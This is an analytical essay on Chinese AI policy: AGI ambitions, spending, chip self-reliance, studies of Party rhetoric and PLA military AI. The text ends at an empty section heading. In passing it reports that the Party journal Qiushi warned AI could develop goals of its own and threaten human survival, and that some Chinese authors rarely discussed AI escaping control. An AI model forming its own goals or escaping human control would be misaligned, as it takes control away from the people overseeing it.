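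The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is the best official evidence that China is interested in AGI. It encourages work on agents, robots and other kinds of AI, and tells officials to "explore" paths to 通用人工智能, general artificial intelligence. The next sentence calls for progress on 通用大模型, general-purpose large models, alongside models for particular industries. Qian thinks the 2017 wording could safely be read as general-purpose AI, but the new plan treats AGI and general-purpose models as separate tracks. This reading is convincing because the drafters are unlikely to have told officials to explore paths to something Chinese companies were already selling.

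Still, the plan does not define the term, and its drafters may have meant something well short of human-level AI. "Explore" is a weak verb for a Chinese plan, and it comes with no target or deadline. The wording also resembles measures that Beijing's city government issued in May 2023, which called for exploring new paths to 通用人工智能, so the national planners may have borrowed a local phrase. One commenter on *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* notes that the subject gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages. By contrast, the plan has a chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data, and another on applying digital technology in every field.

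### The case that Beijing wants AGI

Johnson mainly argues that frontier research and wide adoption support each other, so Beijing does not have to choose between them. Adoption brings revenue and makes the Party look competent, while breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. Johnson's best evidence comes from local initiatives. In 2020 the Beijing city government and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. The institute, led by the computer vision researcher Zhu Songchun, was set up to build agents with human cognitive abilities. In April 2025 Shanghai announced a programme that divided the field into subjects such as embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

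Officials were therefore paying for AGI research under that name two years before ChatGPT. But other local programmes used the name loosely. The "general AI" competitions that Inner Mongolia and Anhui held in 2023 were contests for AI applications, and drew more than 120 companies and 300 teams respectively. Johnson also relies on company statements. Wu Yongming, the head of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Johnson takes this as a sign of what the party-state believes, but Alibaba rents out computing power and has a commercial reason to predict huge demand for it.

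William Hannas, Huey-Meei Chang and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology have argued since 2022 that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI) by several routes. *China's Advanced AI Research* identified 30 Chinese institutions working on some aspect of it, including brain-inspired AI and devices that connect brains to computers. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (2025) described prominent Chinese scientists who doubt that language models alone will lead to AGI. If those scientists are right, comparing spending on language models would miss part of China's effort. But a government can support many lines of research fairly cheaply, so variety is weaker evidence of determination than one very expensive project would be.

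Qian gives the fullest account of how the Chinese idea of AGI differs from the American one. American labs mostly expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and does the research that produce a better AI. Many Chinese scientists instead describe a cycle in which a model takes in images, sound and text, predicts how its physical surroundings will respond to an action, carries out the action through a robot, and learns from the result. This would be slower, but it would need less computing power and use China's factories. Qian suspects that the shortage of chips made the theory more attractive.

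On this account, the push for AGI comes from scientists at state-backed labs, who justify their research as a contribution to AI+. Some of their language reached the Five-Year Plan. Qian concludes that Beijing is curious about AGI but not convinced that it is close, and warns that official vocabulary is a poor guide to the labs' work. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, a company with a reputation for caring only about products, said in February 2026 that AI generated 80 per cent of its newly committed code. Neither organisation used the term "recursive self-improvement", though American engineers probably would.

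Chinese companies and officials spoke more openly about the subject later in 2026. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Xi had told a national conference in July that AI must always stay under human control, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*.

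These statements make it hard to argue, as sceptics could in early 2025, that nobody in authority takes AGI seriously. They are not evidence of a race, since people who fear a technology may want to slow it down. But *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and Mint found officials determined to catch up with the United States first.

### The case for adoption first

*Full Stack* (2025), by RAND, an American research institute that often works for the US government, found that Beijing discusses AI less abstractly than Washington does and mostly in terms of industry. It traced state support through every layer of the business, from chips to robots. That support included subsidised computing power, local pilot zones and an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that Chinese companies compete mainly to make models cheaper, get them into wide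 use and build them into cars, phones and robots. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* goes further and says that only the American companies are racing.

Some prominent people in China agree. Qian cites Gong Ke, the head of an institute on AI strategy, who thinks that bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the "grand narrative" of AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, has drawn a similar contrast between China and the United States. China's shrinking population is another reason to focus on practical uses, since robots that could staff factories and care homes would be useful long before any machine matched a human mind.

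The heads of several leading labs want more than that. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said "Our destination is AGI", and Moonshot's Yang Zhilin called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Robin Li of Baidu was much more doubtful, saying that today's best AI was far from AGI and that nobody yet knew how to get there. But the sceptic's claim is about the state, so it can be true even if some companies are very ambitious.

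A harder problem for the sceptics is that China's choices are partly forced on it. Brookings attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption to a shortage of chips and money as well as to policy. A leadership that wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also praise practical uses, so the emphasis on applications is only moderate evidence of what Beijing would do if it had enough chips and money.

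### Spending in early 2025 and late 2026

The sceptic's strongest evidence in 2025 was that China's companies were spending far less than American ones and that the country's chips were scattered among small data centres. ChinaTalk said the verdict would change if the government or major investors began concentrating resources on a large scale and also changed their public tone.

Spending has since grown greatly. Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects 13 listed Chinese companies to double their investment in AI infrastructure in 2026, according to *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026). World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國* also gives Rhodium's figures for start-ups. World Journal's *紐時：北京挹注AI實力 經濟卻陷通縮泥淖* cites a Bloomberg report on a plan for state companies to build data centres around the country. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's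 computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, an advanced AI chip from 2022.

| | Early 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Large companies | Alibaba plans about $17.5 billion a year; Amazon alone spent $77.8 billion in 2024 | 13 companies expect to spend $139 billion this year |
| Start-ups | Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raise about 9 billion yuan in the whole of 2025 | The same four raise 179 billion yuan in eight months |
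| State-directed finance | The Bank of China promises about $28 billion a year for AI, robotics, new materials and other fields | State companies plan to spend about $59 billion a year on data centres |
| Computing power | No cluster of 100,000 chips | The equivalent of 2.7 to 2.8 million H100s in the whole country |

Most of these figures are not comparable across a row, but there is little doubt about their direction. China has also gained ground on the United States. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, cites a Rhodium estimate that Chinese companies invested about a tenth as much as American ones in data centres in 2025. For 2026, Rhodium puts China's AI build-out at 15 to 20 per cent of the American level.

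Researchers affiliated with the China Finance 40 Forum give a higher estimate. They put China's total AI spending in 2026 at $220 billion, about a quarter of America's $840 billion, according to The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest* (2026). Their Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models. If the American total covers only capital investment, the fair comparison is $160 billion with $840 billion, or 19 per cent, which agrees with Rhodium's estimate. On any of these measures, China is spending much less than a country would if it meant to win a race that depended on computing power, but it may be unable to spend more. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026, and their AI labs' revenue covers less than 8 per cent of what the 13 companies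 are investing.

The estimates of China's computing power are less certain than their close agreement suggests. ChinaTalk reached 2.7 million H100 equivalents by counting chips and 2.8 million by counting the work that chips do. The second method assumes that only 20 per cent of China's chips are working at any moment. ChinaTalk's own range for that share is 10 to 30 per cent, so the total could be anywhere from about 1.9 million to 5.6 million. The same estimate assigns about 128,000 H100 equivalents to training models and 431,000 to running them. If that is roughly right, China uses most of its active chips to serve users, which is consistent with the adoption-first view. But American companies also use many of their chips this way, so the split is weak evidence of anything particular to China.

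### What the state pays for

State funding is better evidence of what Beijing wants than company investment. According to a summary on the Greek news site Enikos, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that funds under state guidance had put more than $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, and nearly all of it came before ChatGPT was released. Private investors put $285 billion into American AI in 2025 alone. The Chinese government and state banks promised several hundred billion dollars in further funding that year.

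The newspaper also described Xi's visit in February 2026 to a technology park outside Beijing, where the city gives companies free computing power worth tens of millions of dollars. Xi praised China's ability to concentrate resources on major undertakings, which sounds like the approach an AGI project would need, but the park is much more varied. Its exhibits include chips for nuclear missiles and brain implants to help paralysed patients speak. The Bank of China's programme was also broad, covering drones and biological manufacturing as well as AI models.

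So ChinaTalk's test has been only partly met. Public statements have changed, and the data-centre programme is large enough to matter. But state companies are to build the centres in many places, and hospitals, factories and ministries could all use them. The evidence still fits a broad industrial policy better than a single national project to build AGI.

Spending can also show how much a government is prepared to give up. A second New York Times article that month linked China's progress in AI to its weak economy. Xu Chenggang, the economist who traces Chinese communism to imperial institutions, told the paper that each yuan of state support for technology was a yuan not spent on jobs and consumption. Baker (2026), in *NYT Tells Us China's Economy is Crashing, Again*, replied that China suffers from too little demand, so its AI investment cannot be taking resources from the rest of the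 economy. Baker is probably right that AI did not cause the slump. But the government could have borrowed the same money for pensions or wages, so its choice shows that it values technological strength highly, though either fear or ambition might explain why.

### Chips and self-reliance

Beijing's handling of foreign chips is better evidence of whether it is racing to build AGI than its total spending is. When Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip industry, Brookings reports. Regulators also discouraged companies from using Nvidia's lesser chips, and at times blocked them, to make China's AI sanctions-proof, according to Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* (2026). A government that expected AGI within a few years, and wanted above all to build it first, would instead let its companies buy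 every good chip they could find.

Beijing's limits on Nvidia chips set back Chinese labs, which are short of computing power, because Huawei's chips are slower and scarcer. RAND had found in 2025 that fewer than ten models had been trained on Huawei hardware. Beijing gave up some progress now for independence later, as a government might if it expected a long competition. The evidence is not conclusive, since the limits were not a complete ban and Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries. But it is stronger evidence against a short sprint to AGI than anything in the official plans is for one.

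The larger question is whether China seeks independence in chips to defend itself or to prepare for aggression. The order of events helps somewhat.

| Period | American steps | Chinese steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | Blocks sales of advanced Intel processors to Chinese supercomputing centres | Creates a national chip fund and sets targets for domestic components |
| 2018–20 | Cuts off ZTE for a time, blacklists Huawei and then stops foreign factories from making its chips with American equipment | Adds a second, larger round to the chip fund |
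| 2022–24 | Restricts AI chips and chipmaking equipment, then extends the rules to weaker chips and advanced memory | Adds a third round of $47 billion and restricts exports of some minerals |
| 2025 | Blocks Nvidia's H20, allows it again, and in December agrees to sales of the H200 | Discourages companies from buying Nvidia chips |
| 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in overseas data centres | Limits imports of the H200 and makes self-reliance a theme of the Five-Year Plan |

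China created its chip fund in 2014, eight years before the broad American export controls, so the controls cannot fully explain its effort to make its own chips. It was already spending more on imported chips than on imported oil, and in 2013 the American contractor Edward Snowden had revealed how widely US intelligence agencies used American technology companies for surveillance. Both were reasons to want domestic chips, but a government planning to challenge the United States would have wanted them too.

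After 2018 the effort grew, much as the security dilemma would predict. RAND attributes China's stronger emphasis on self-reliance to rising tension with the United States, and expects the controls to strengthen parts of China's chip industry even as they slow its AI. The controls also hit China where it was weakest. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) judge in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* that the rich democracies of the G7 and their partners dominate semiconductors and cloud computing, while China dominates critical raw materials and connected devices.

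The H200 decision was a rare chance to see how China would respond when Washington eased the pressure. If Beijing had been responding only to American restrictions, it might have relaxed as well, and it did not. This is some evidence that self-reliance has become a goal in its own right. But Washington had already blocked and unblocked the H20 within a few months of 2025, so Chinese officials had good reason to think it might reverse the H200 decision too. The new restrictions of November 2026 will have confirmed this for them. Because Washington could withdraw its permission at any time, China's response is a poor guide to how it would react to lasting reassurance.

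Import limits also make little sense if China is preparing for an early war. A government that expected to attack Taiwan within a year or two would know it was about to lose access to foreign chips, and would have a strong reason to stockpile them first, as Chinese companies did with Nvidia chips before earlier export controls. Giving domestic chipmakers the orders instead makes more sense if Beijing has many years to build up the industry, though this isn't evidence of what it might do after that.

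Even a purely defensive programme would make a future war less damaging to China. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, used to make Alibaba's too, but American sanctions have forced Alibaba to find suppliers at home. The less Chinese companies depend on factories in Taiwan, the less they would lose if a war destroyed those factories, and the less Beijing would fear new sanctions. Western governments therefore have a reason to worry about Chinese self-reliance whatever its motive.

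### Why AGI does not settle the question of hostility

If Johnson is right that Beijing wants AGI, China's leaders might be seeking supremacy, or they might be acting defensively because they fear an American monopoly on it. American companies are openly racing to build AGI, and many of their leaders give fear of China as a reason.

Putting adoption first doesn't prove that China's aims are modest either. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Luong (2026) argues that free Chinese models gain users, improve through use and then gain more users, which strengthens China's hold on industry. VandeHei argues that a country that has already spread AI through its economy could put a much better model to work almost at once. In *China doesn’t want to catch up with the US in tech* (Liu, 2026), Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group says that China now wants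 to lead in several technologies after years of trying to catch up. It could try to do so through robots and cheap software without racing to AGI.

China's budgets and import limits fit bounded strategic rivalry somewhat better than a plan to take America's place. This inference is weak because China is short of chips, but the shortage may not last. If Chinese chipmakers caught up and Beijing then gathered several hundred thousand of their best chips for one or two laboratories, that would be far better evidence of a bid for first place than half a sentence in a five-year plan.

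## Counting words in speeches and newspapers

A phrase in a single plan can be read in several ways, so some researchers use computers to trace phrases through thousands of official texts, including years of newspapers and speeches. This makes it harder for analysts to quote only the lines that suit them. *What Does China Want?* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), published in *International Security*, is the best-known attempt to judge China's aims this way. It concludes that China is a status quo power with limited aims, more concerned with stability at home than with its position abroad. The article covers foreign policy in general, not AI, but if its conclusion is right, Herman and Tsang have both misjudged the Chinese leadership.

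### What Kang, Wong and Chan counted

Kang and colleagues drew on about 12,000 articles from the People's Daily, hundreds of speeches by Xi and other senior officials, and the theory journal *Qiushi*. They chose these sources because the leadership approves their content. The People's Daily also suits counting because its length and its formal, repetitive style have changed little over its history, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media. If a phrase becomes more common there, the Party's line has probably changed.

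The researchers focused on three expressions. Kang, Wong and Chan's *What China Doesn't Want* (2025), a shorter article for *Foreign Affairs*, presents some of their results. The Sinica Podcast interviewed them, and a review on its website summarises their findings on "struggle".

| Expression | What they found | How they read it |
|---|---|---|
| "Struggle" (斗争) | Mostly refers to corruption, poverty and governance | Leaders worry more about problems at home than about foreign enemies |
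| "Rise of the East, decline of the West" (东升西降) | Only 32 People's Daily articles contain it, though Xi has used it since 2021 | It describes a trend and does not set a goal |
| "No intention to replace the United States" (无意取代美国) | Often follows the previous phrase when Xi uses it | China does not want America's position |

They also analysed the 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi mentioned the United States, and found that he most often linked it with engagement, cooperation and development. They then read 290 speeches by Xi and two of his foreign ministers, in Chinese and English, and found no wish in any of them to be a hegemon that sets the world's rules alone.

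They also cite China's territorial record, arguing that nearly all of Beijing's disputes go back at least to the nineteenth century and that its claims have not grown with its power. China covers about 9.4 million square kilometres, compared with 13 million under the Qing dynasty at its height, and it is not demanding the difference back from Russia, Mongolia and others. In the 1960s it gave up more than 500 square kilometres to North Korea, and in 1999 and 2000 it signed border treaties with Vietnam. Ceding land is stronger evidence of intent than any speech, but China was much weaker when it made these concessions, so they are better evidence of its aims then than now.

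If the claims are as old as Kang and colleagues think, communist rule cannot have created them, which counts against the idea that the Party's system is the source of China's quarrels. The Nationalists, who governed China before 1949, published the first official map of China's claim to the South China Sea, and they wanted Taiwan back too. But the history is less continuous than Kang and colleagues suggest. In 1936 Mao told the American journalist Edgar Snow that the Communists would help Taiwan, then a Japanese colony, to win its independence.

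The conclusion also depends on how one classifies Taiwan. Kang and colleagues treat it as territory that other countries have agreed, at least diplomatically, is Chinese. But Washington "acknowledges" Beijing's position and does not endorse it, and Beijing has never governed the island. By their definition, China could invade Taiwan and still be a status quo power. Their "limited aims" therefore include control of Taiwan, the issue most likely to cause a war with the United States.

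### What a count can miss

Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues responded in the same journal a year later with four letters, published under the title *Correspondence* (2026). Rush Doshi, who had worked on China policy in Joe Biden's White House, wrote one, and Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall wrote another. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University each wrote one of the other two. Kang, Wong and Chan published a reply alongside the letters.

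Ghiselli and Hall objected that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. In December 2025, for instance, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "a certain major power" of tearing up agreements and undermining multilateralism, Hass reports in *China's Great Power Vision Comes into Focus*. Scobell and He note that the national security white paper of May 2025 similarly blamed "some countries" for trade and technology wars against China.

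This is a serious problem for the analysis of the 176 speeches. Leaders often name another country when welcoming its president or courting its businesses, and avoid the name when they criticise it. Speeches that mention the United States are therefore likely to be friendlier than Xi's speeches as a whole. One exception came in March 2023, when Xi told a group of political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China. The remark made news around the world because Xi so rarely named the country when criticising it, but it would hardly alter an average over 176 speeches.

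Ghiselli and Hall also argued that old aims can become more dangerous. They wrote that China has acted more often and taken greater risks as its capabilities have grown, and pointed to its clashes with neighbours. Even if Kang and colleagues are right that China wants no more territory than before, its neighbours could still have more reason to be afraid.

Counts of words that officials use openly can mislead too. *Douzheng* ("struggle") appears 22 times in Xi's report to the 2022 Party congress. Brookings' *Douzheng unraveling Xi Jinping's call for struggle* sorts these uses into six senses. Seven uses concern fighting spirit as a personal quality, four the armed forces, and two resistance to foreign interference. Only about a quarter, then, clearly concern the armed forces or foreign interference, which broadly supports Kang and colleagues. But an analyst who reported only the total could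 have made the speech sound like a call to arms. David Bandurski of the China Media Project, who studies Party slogans, complained that spreadsheets of keywords from such reports had sometimes added to the confusion.

According to Pearls and Irritations' *We want to know what China wants*, Doshi mainly objected that Kang and colleagues had selected evidence in a way that made silence look like proof. Silence about an aim is informative only if newspapers would have mentioned the aim if it existed, and Chinese newspapers leave out a great deal. Stanford SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice* describes a study of 708 Chinese newspapers at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In the weeks before coverage surged on 21 January 2020, they together published fewer than 50 articles a day on the virus, nearly all from official scripts. Anyone counting words in those newspapers would have found almost no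 sign of the epidemic, although officials were already fighting it.

The People's Daily has also printed less foreign news under Xi, according to research by the political scientist Jack Zhang described in the University of Kansas' *Official newspaper of China has reduced foreign news coverage*. This will make the newspaper seem more inward-looking whatever its government intends.

Even a clear change in language can mislead. Hass searched a large database of Chinese newspapers and journals for "American decline" and found that mentions had dropped sharply, although Chinese commentators were increasingly confident that the gap with the United States was closing. Hass suspects that Beijing toned down the language to avoid provoking Trump. An analyst who relied only on the counts could conclude that Beijing had become less convinced of America's decline.

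Word counts can also understate a goal's importance, because officials may work for decades towards a line in a congress report that is counted only once. Chinese state media promoted Kang and colleagues' study abroad, and CGTN's *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025) stressed that terms such as "global leader" are largely absent from authoritative Chinese texts. But in the official English version of his 2017 congress report, Xi said China should by mid-century be "a global leader in terms of composite national strength and international influence". The Chinese is slightly milder, closer to "a leading country". The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"*, a close reading of Xi's congress reports, finds that they contain the large ambitions Kang and colleagues say are missing.

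### Reading Party texts for strategy

Doshi had used a different method in his 2021 book *The Long Game*, which argues that China has pursued a strategy to displace the United States since the end of the Cold War. He collected Party congress reports, leaders' speeches and memoirs, and ranked them by authority. He looked for changes in the leadership's basic formula for foreign policy, then checked whether China's military, economic and diplomatic conduct changed at about the same time.

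Doshi found three stages. After 1989, following Deng's advice to hide its capabilities and bide its time, China quietly tried to blunt American power, for example by buying submarines, mines and missiles that could keep American ships at a distance. After the financial crisis of 2008, Hu Jintao, then China's leader, called for "actively accomplishing something", and China began building a regional order of its own. In an excerpt in China Leadership Monitor, Doshi dates the third, more global stage from the phrase "great changes unseen in a century". He traces the phrase to discussions of Western decline, including a 2009 essay on American economic hegemony by Yuan Peng, a scholar at the Ministry of State Security's think tank.

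Hu's revision shows how the two methods differ. Deng's advice already included "do something", and Hu essentially put "actively" in front of it. The extra word would barely change a count across 12,000 articles, but Chinese diplomats would have noticed it at once. Kang and colleagues give the most weight to what officials repeat, whereas Doshi looks mainly for changes in their wording. The risk in Doshi's method is that a reader who expects a turning point can mistake a minor change in wording for one.

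His checks against conduct make the book much more careful than Pillsbury's, but they do not fully solve the problem, because China was also growing richer. Aircraft carriers cost far more than mines, and a government with purely defensive aims might also have bought them once it could afford to. The phrase "great changes unseen in a century" could likewise describe the world rather than set out a plan for it. Kang, Wong and Chan interpret the rise of the East this way in *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks*, published in Pearls and Irritations.

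Doshi's account, if correct, is stronger evidence of deliberate strategic rivalry than of inherent hostility. He argues that each change in Chinese strategy followed a change in how powerful or threatening the United States looked to Beijing. In his account, Chinese leaders kept the same long-term goal but responded to what America did, so American policy could at least affect how they pursued it.

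### Do peaceful messages at home bind the government?

Kang and colleagues concede that nobody can know whether China's stated goals are empty rhetoric, but they argue that the words are at least what China wants its own people to believe. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *Correspondence*, objects that this is different from what China's leaders themselves believe.

Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* defends Kang and colleagues with a more ambitious argument. The Party repeats its peaceful message in schools, on the evening news and in the training of its 100 million members. People come to expect the government to act peacefully, so it would be damaged politically if it visibly did the opposite. If this is right, it matters less whether the original message was sincere, because even a cynical government would have limited its own choices.

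For the argument to work, citizens would have to recognise an aggressive act as a contradiction and have some way to punish the government for it. Both are doubtful in China. The Party would present a war over Taiwan as the recovery of Chinese land, and many people would see no conflict with peaceful development. It can also drop a message quickly. The government praised its strict Covid policy for almost three years, then abandoned it within weeks in December 2022. Street protests preceded the change, so public opinion may well have mattered, but years of praise did not stop the government from dropping the policy.

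Chinese citizens also hear less peaceful messages. MERICS's *China's domestic debates under shadow geopolitics* found that coverage on Toutiao, a popular news app, consistently portrays America as chaotic and China as its calm successor. Jamestown Foundation's *Party messaging belies international outreach* examined almost 40 People's Daily articles about the United States and its allies from two weeks in January 2026. The newspaper's coverage of these countries was often far harsher than Xi's tone when he met allied leaders that month. Scobell and He, by contrast, think Beijing describes its main priorities consistently at home and abroad. Both findings could be true, since a government can be open about its priorities and still be polite to foreign leaders.

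Where domestic messages do bind the Party, they probably make it more stubborn. Every Chinese schoolchild learns that Taiwan must return to China, so a leader who gave it up would be breaking a promise that everyone would recognise. Putting pressure on the Philippines would break no similar promise. The argument that domestic messages constrain the Party is therefore a better reason to expect firmness on China's core claims than to expect restraint elsewhere.

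The messages may still be useful as a warning. Governments that expect a long war usually prepare their people for sacrifice, and China's would find it hard to do so without millions of people noticing. It would be alarming if schoolbooks and Party training suddenly began to stress the need to fight outside China's claimed territory. That has not happened, which is mildly reassuring about the near future, though a surprise attack would need less preparation.

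### Would an ambitious state talk differently?

A reader of Pekingnology's article raised a more basic objection, that few countries have announced a wish for hegemony before seeking it. Imperial Japan spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from Western rule, and other expanding powers said that they were protecting their trade or reuniting their people. If China wanted to dominate Asia, its official language might look much as it does now. In that case, reading 12,000 articles instead of 1,200 would measure the language more precisely but would hardly help to judge China's intent, because governments talk this way whether or not they seek hegemony.

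Kang and colleagues point out that American leaders of both parties speak openly of primacy, while Chinese leaders do not. But the United States already leads, so it risks little by saying that it wants to stay ahead. A rising country that announced the same aim would alarm its neighbours and push them towards Washington. We would therefore expect silence from a Chinese government with modest aims, and also from a patient one with large aims.

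The objection is weaker as a defence of Herman's claim that the Party wants to remake other societies. Governments that want to convert the world generally have to say so in public. Soviet leaders openly predicted the victory of communism everywhere, partly because they needed foreign communists to work for it. Chinese leaders say that their socialism is specific to China, and Kang and colleagues report that Xi told an internal audience in 2023 that the Chinese model could not be exported. This is some evidence against Herman's claim, but it is limited because outsiders can see only the internal speeches that the Party chooses to release, and because Xi also offered China's path in 2017 as "a new option" for developing countries.

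Pekingnology complains that Western analysts dismiss China's peaceful statements as lies and accept its hostile ones as sincere. Giving them unequal weight can be reasonable, because a statement is more believable when it harms the speaker, and admitting aggressive aims would usually harm China abroad. But threats can also win a politician applause at home, so they are not always admissions. Analysts would do better to ask what each speaker stood to gain than to trust either the peaceful statements or the hostile ones as a group.

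The same discipline should apply to people who think China wants dominance. Minran Liu of the University of Queensland, writing in Pearls and Irritations, observes that they can take China's military growth, its anger at American deployments and even its fear of containment as signs of ambition. Liu asks what evidence would change their minds. If no evidence would, they have assumed China's intentions rather than investigated them.

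### How far this applies to AI

The finding that China has limited aims applies only partly to AI. Kang and colleagues rely on the age of China's territorial claims and on how seldom its leaders speak of leading the world. Neither is much help in judging China's aims in AI, where there are no borders to dispute and Chinese officials constantly speak of leadership. The 2017 plan set a date for achieving it, and Xi told the Politburo in 2025 to "win the advantage". A researcher who applied the same method to AI documents would find frequent statements of ambition. That would not refute Kang and colleagues, because a country can want the best technology without wanting anyone's land, and American plans contain similar language.

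Counting would also be harder. One Chinese term covers both human-level AI and ordinary chatbots, and another means both safety and security, so a count would mix together very different aims. Euphemisms would also cause errors. Hass reports that at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi warned against letting one country develop AI as "a solo performance" and urged countries to work together. A count would record this as a friendly remark about cooperation, though it was probably also a criticism of the United States.

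To distinguish between the rival explanations, a study would need to weight documents by their authority, include the usual euphemisms and apply the same word list to American texts. It could then compare Chinese language before and after the American chip controls of October 2022. The security dilemma would be more plausible if talk of rivalry and self-reliance rose mainly after American restrictions, and strategic rivalry by design would be more plausible if it had been rising steadily since well before the 2017 plan. Such a study would still reveal little about military AI, because the PLA has strong reasons to keep its plans out of the People's Daily. Researchers have learned more about those plans from the PLA's procurement notices.

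## Military AI programmes: what China is building and what that shows

The PLA has to tell suppliers what it wants to buy, so its tenders contain details that don't appear in its newspapers. The tenders describe software for finding submarines, coordinating drones and faking videos, along with a lot of equipment for running networks and guarding gates. The PLA almost certainly wants AI in nearly everything it does. Analysts disagree about how much of the technology works, and about whether China's choice of programmes differs enough from other countries' to be evidence of hostile aims.

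### Intelligentised warfare

PLA theorists describe modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gives the armed forces modern ships, tanks and aircraft, and informatisation connects them through sensors and networks. The third stage, intelligentised warfare, uses AI in sensing, decision-making and weapons, partly because people can no longer keep up with the data. Xi told the 2017 Party congress that the PLA should speed up this last stage, three months after the 2017 plan listed military command among the uses of AI.

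The government's defence white paper of July 2019 presented the idea to foreign readers, stating in its official English version that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The white paper accused the United States of seeking absolute military superiority, and admitted that the PLA lagged far behind the world's leading armed forces and had not finished mechanising. As with the 2017 plan, either fear or ambition could explain this language.

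Later texts are more ambitious. In *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) cite Xi's 2020 formula, which ties all three steps to the goal of a world-class military by mid-century. In March 2025 Xi told PLA delegates to speed up "new quality combat power", which a PLA general explained as winning future wars through research in fields such as AI and big data.

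Much of what the PLA publishes about AI concerns the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the damage. Software might pick a ship out of satellite images, combine the sighting with radar and sonar data, predict the ship's course and recommend which missile battery should fire. Officers from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theatre Command, which is responsible for operations against Taiwan, described a system in which commanders would issue a live list of targets and software would compare the available weapons and assign the strikes. Wang and colleagues think present AI suits the early steps much better than the later ones, because recognising a tank is easier for software than judging what to do about it in the confusion of battle.

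The PLA complains of "five incapables", things its officers often struggle to do, such as judging a situation or coping with surprises. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, think this distrust of officers helps to explain the PLA's interest in decision software. They also connect AI with "system destruction warfare", the PLA's theory that it should paralyse an enemy by hitting its sensors, communications and command posts. A country could plan to fight this aggressively whether or not it meant to start the war.

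### What Chinese military authors write

In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a review of 58 Chinese journal articles on AI and future weapons, written since 2016 by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. None was authoritative, but CSET reasoned that people who work on the technology may give a better idea of its development than high-level plans do.

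The authors hoped AI would make it cheaper and easier to find and strike targets, but also believed it would undermine strategic stability, the condition in which neither side has much reason to strike first. They argued most often that AI could make miscalculation or escalation more likely and weaken a country's ability to retaliate. Some feared that American advances, including an AI-enabled anti-ship missile and software that finds and exploits flaws in computer networks, could overwhelm Chinese air defences or leave commanders too little time to react. They also tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes because they relied on outdated projections. CSET compared this to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles.

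These articles are some of the best evidence for the security dilemma, because their authors wrote mainly for other Chinese specialists. But engineers who want research money have good reason to stress a foreign threat, and CSET found that the authors often cited China's gap with the United States to justify more investment. CSET therefore warned Washington against racing, while admitting that nobody knew whether China would respond to American restraint. In 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden stated that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, but this covers only one of the dangers these authors described.

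Wang and colleagues later reviewed more than 100 articles published in 16 Chinese journals between January 2024 and July 2025. The articles often discussed scarce data, deceptive enemy signals and officers who trust software too much, but rarely discussed escalation or AI that escapes control. In one exception, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that a "hegemonic country" with autonomous weapons would intervene abroad more readily. The CSET sample and this one are too different to show that Chinese experts stopped worrying about escalation after 2020. CSET was looking for arguments about stability, while many of the later articles cover technical subjects, such as improving sonar, that give an author no reason to discuss nuclear war.

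The later articles also express some open ambition. Fu Wanjuan, a professor at the same university, wrote of creating a "generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries. This suggests a wish to surpass them, though it is one professor's wording, and American officers talk about keeping their own lead in similar terms.

Wang and colleagues found many reports of PLA units using AI in warehouses and training. They found faster kill chains only as concepts in the PLA's own publications. The PLA has probably made progress since then. According to the Syrian news agency SANA, the commission that advises Congress on China reported in November 2026 that PLA exercises that year had included AI for recognising targets, allocating fire and supporting commanders' decisions. Exercises are better evidence of what the PLA can do than articles are, but performing these tasks in an exercise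 is much easier than performing them against an enemy that jams and deceives.

### What the purchasing records contain

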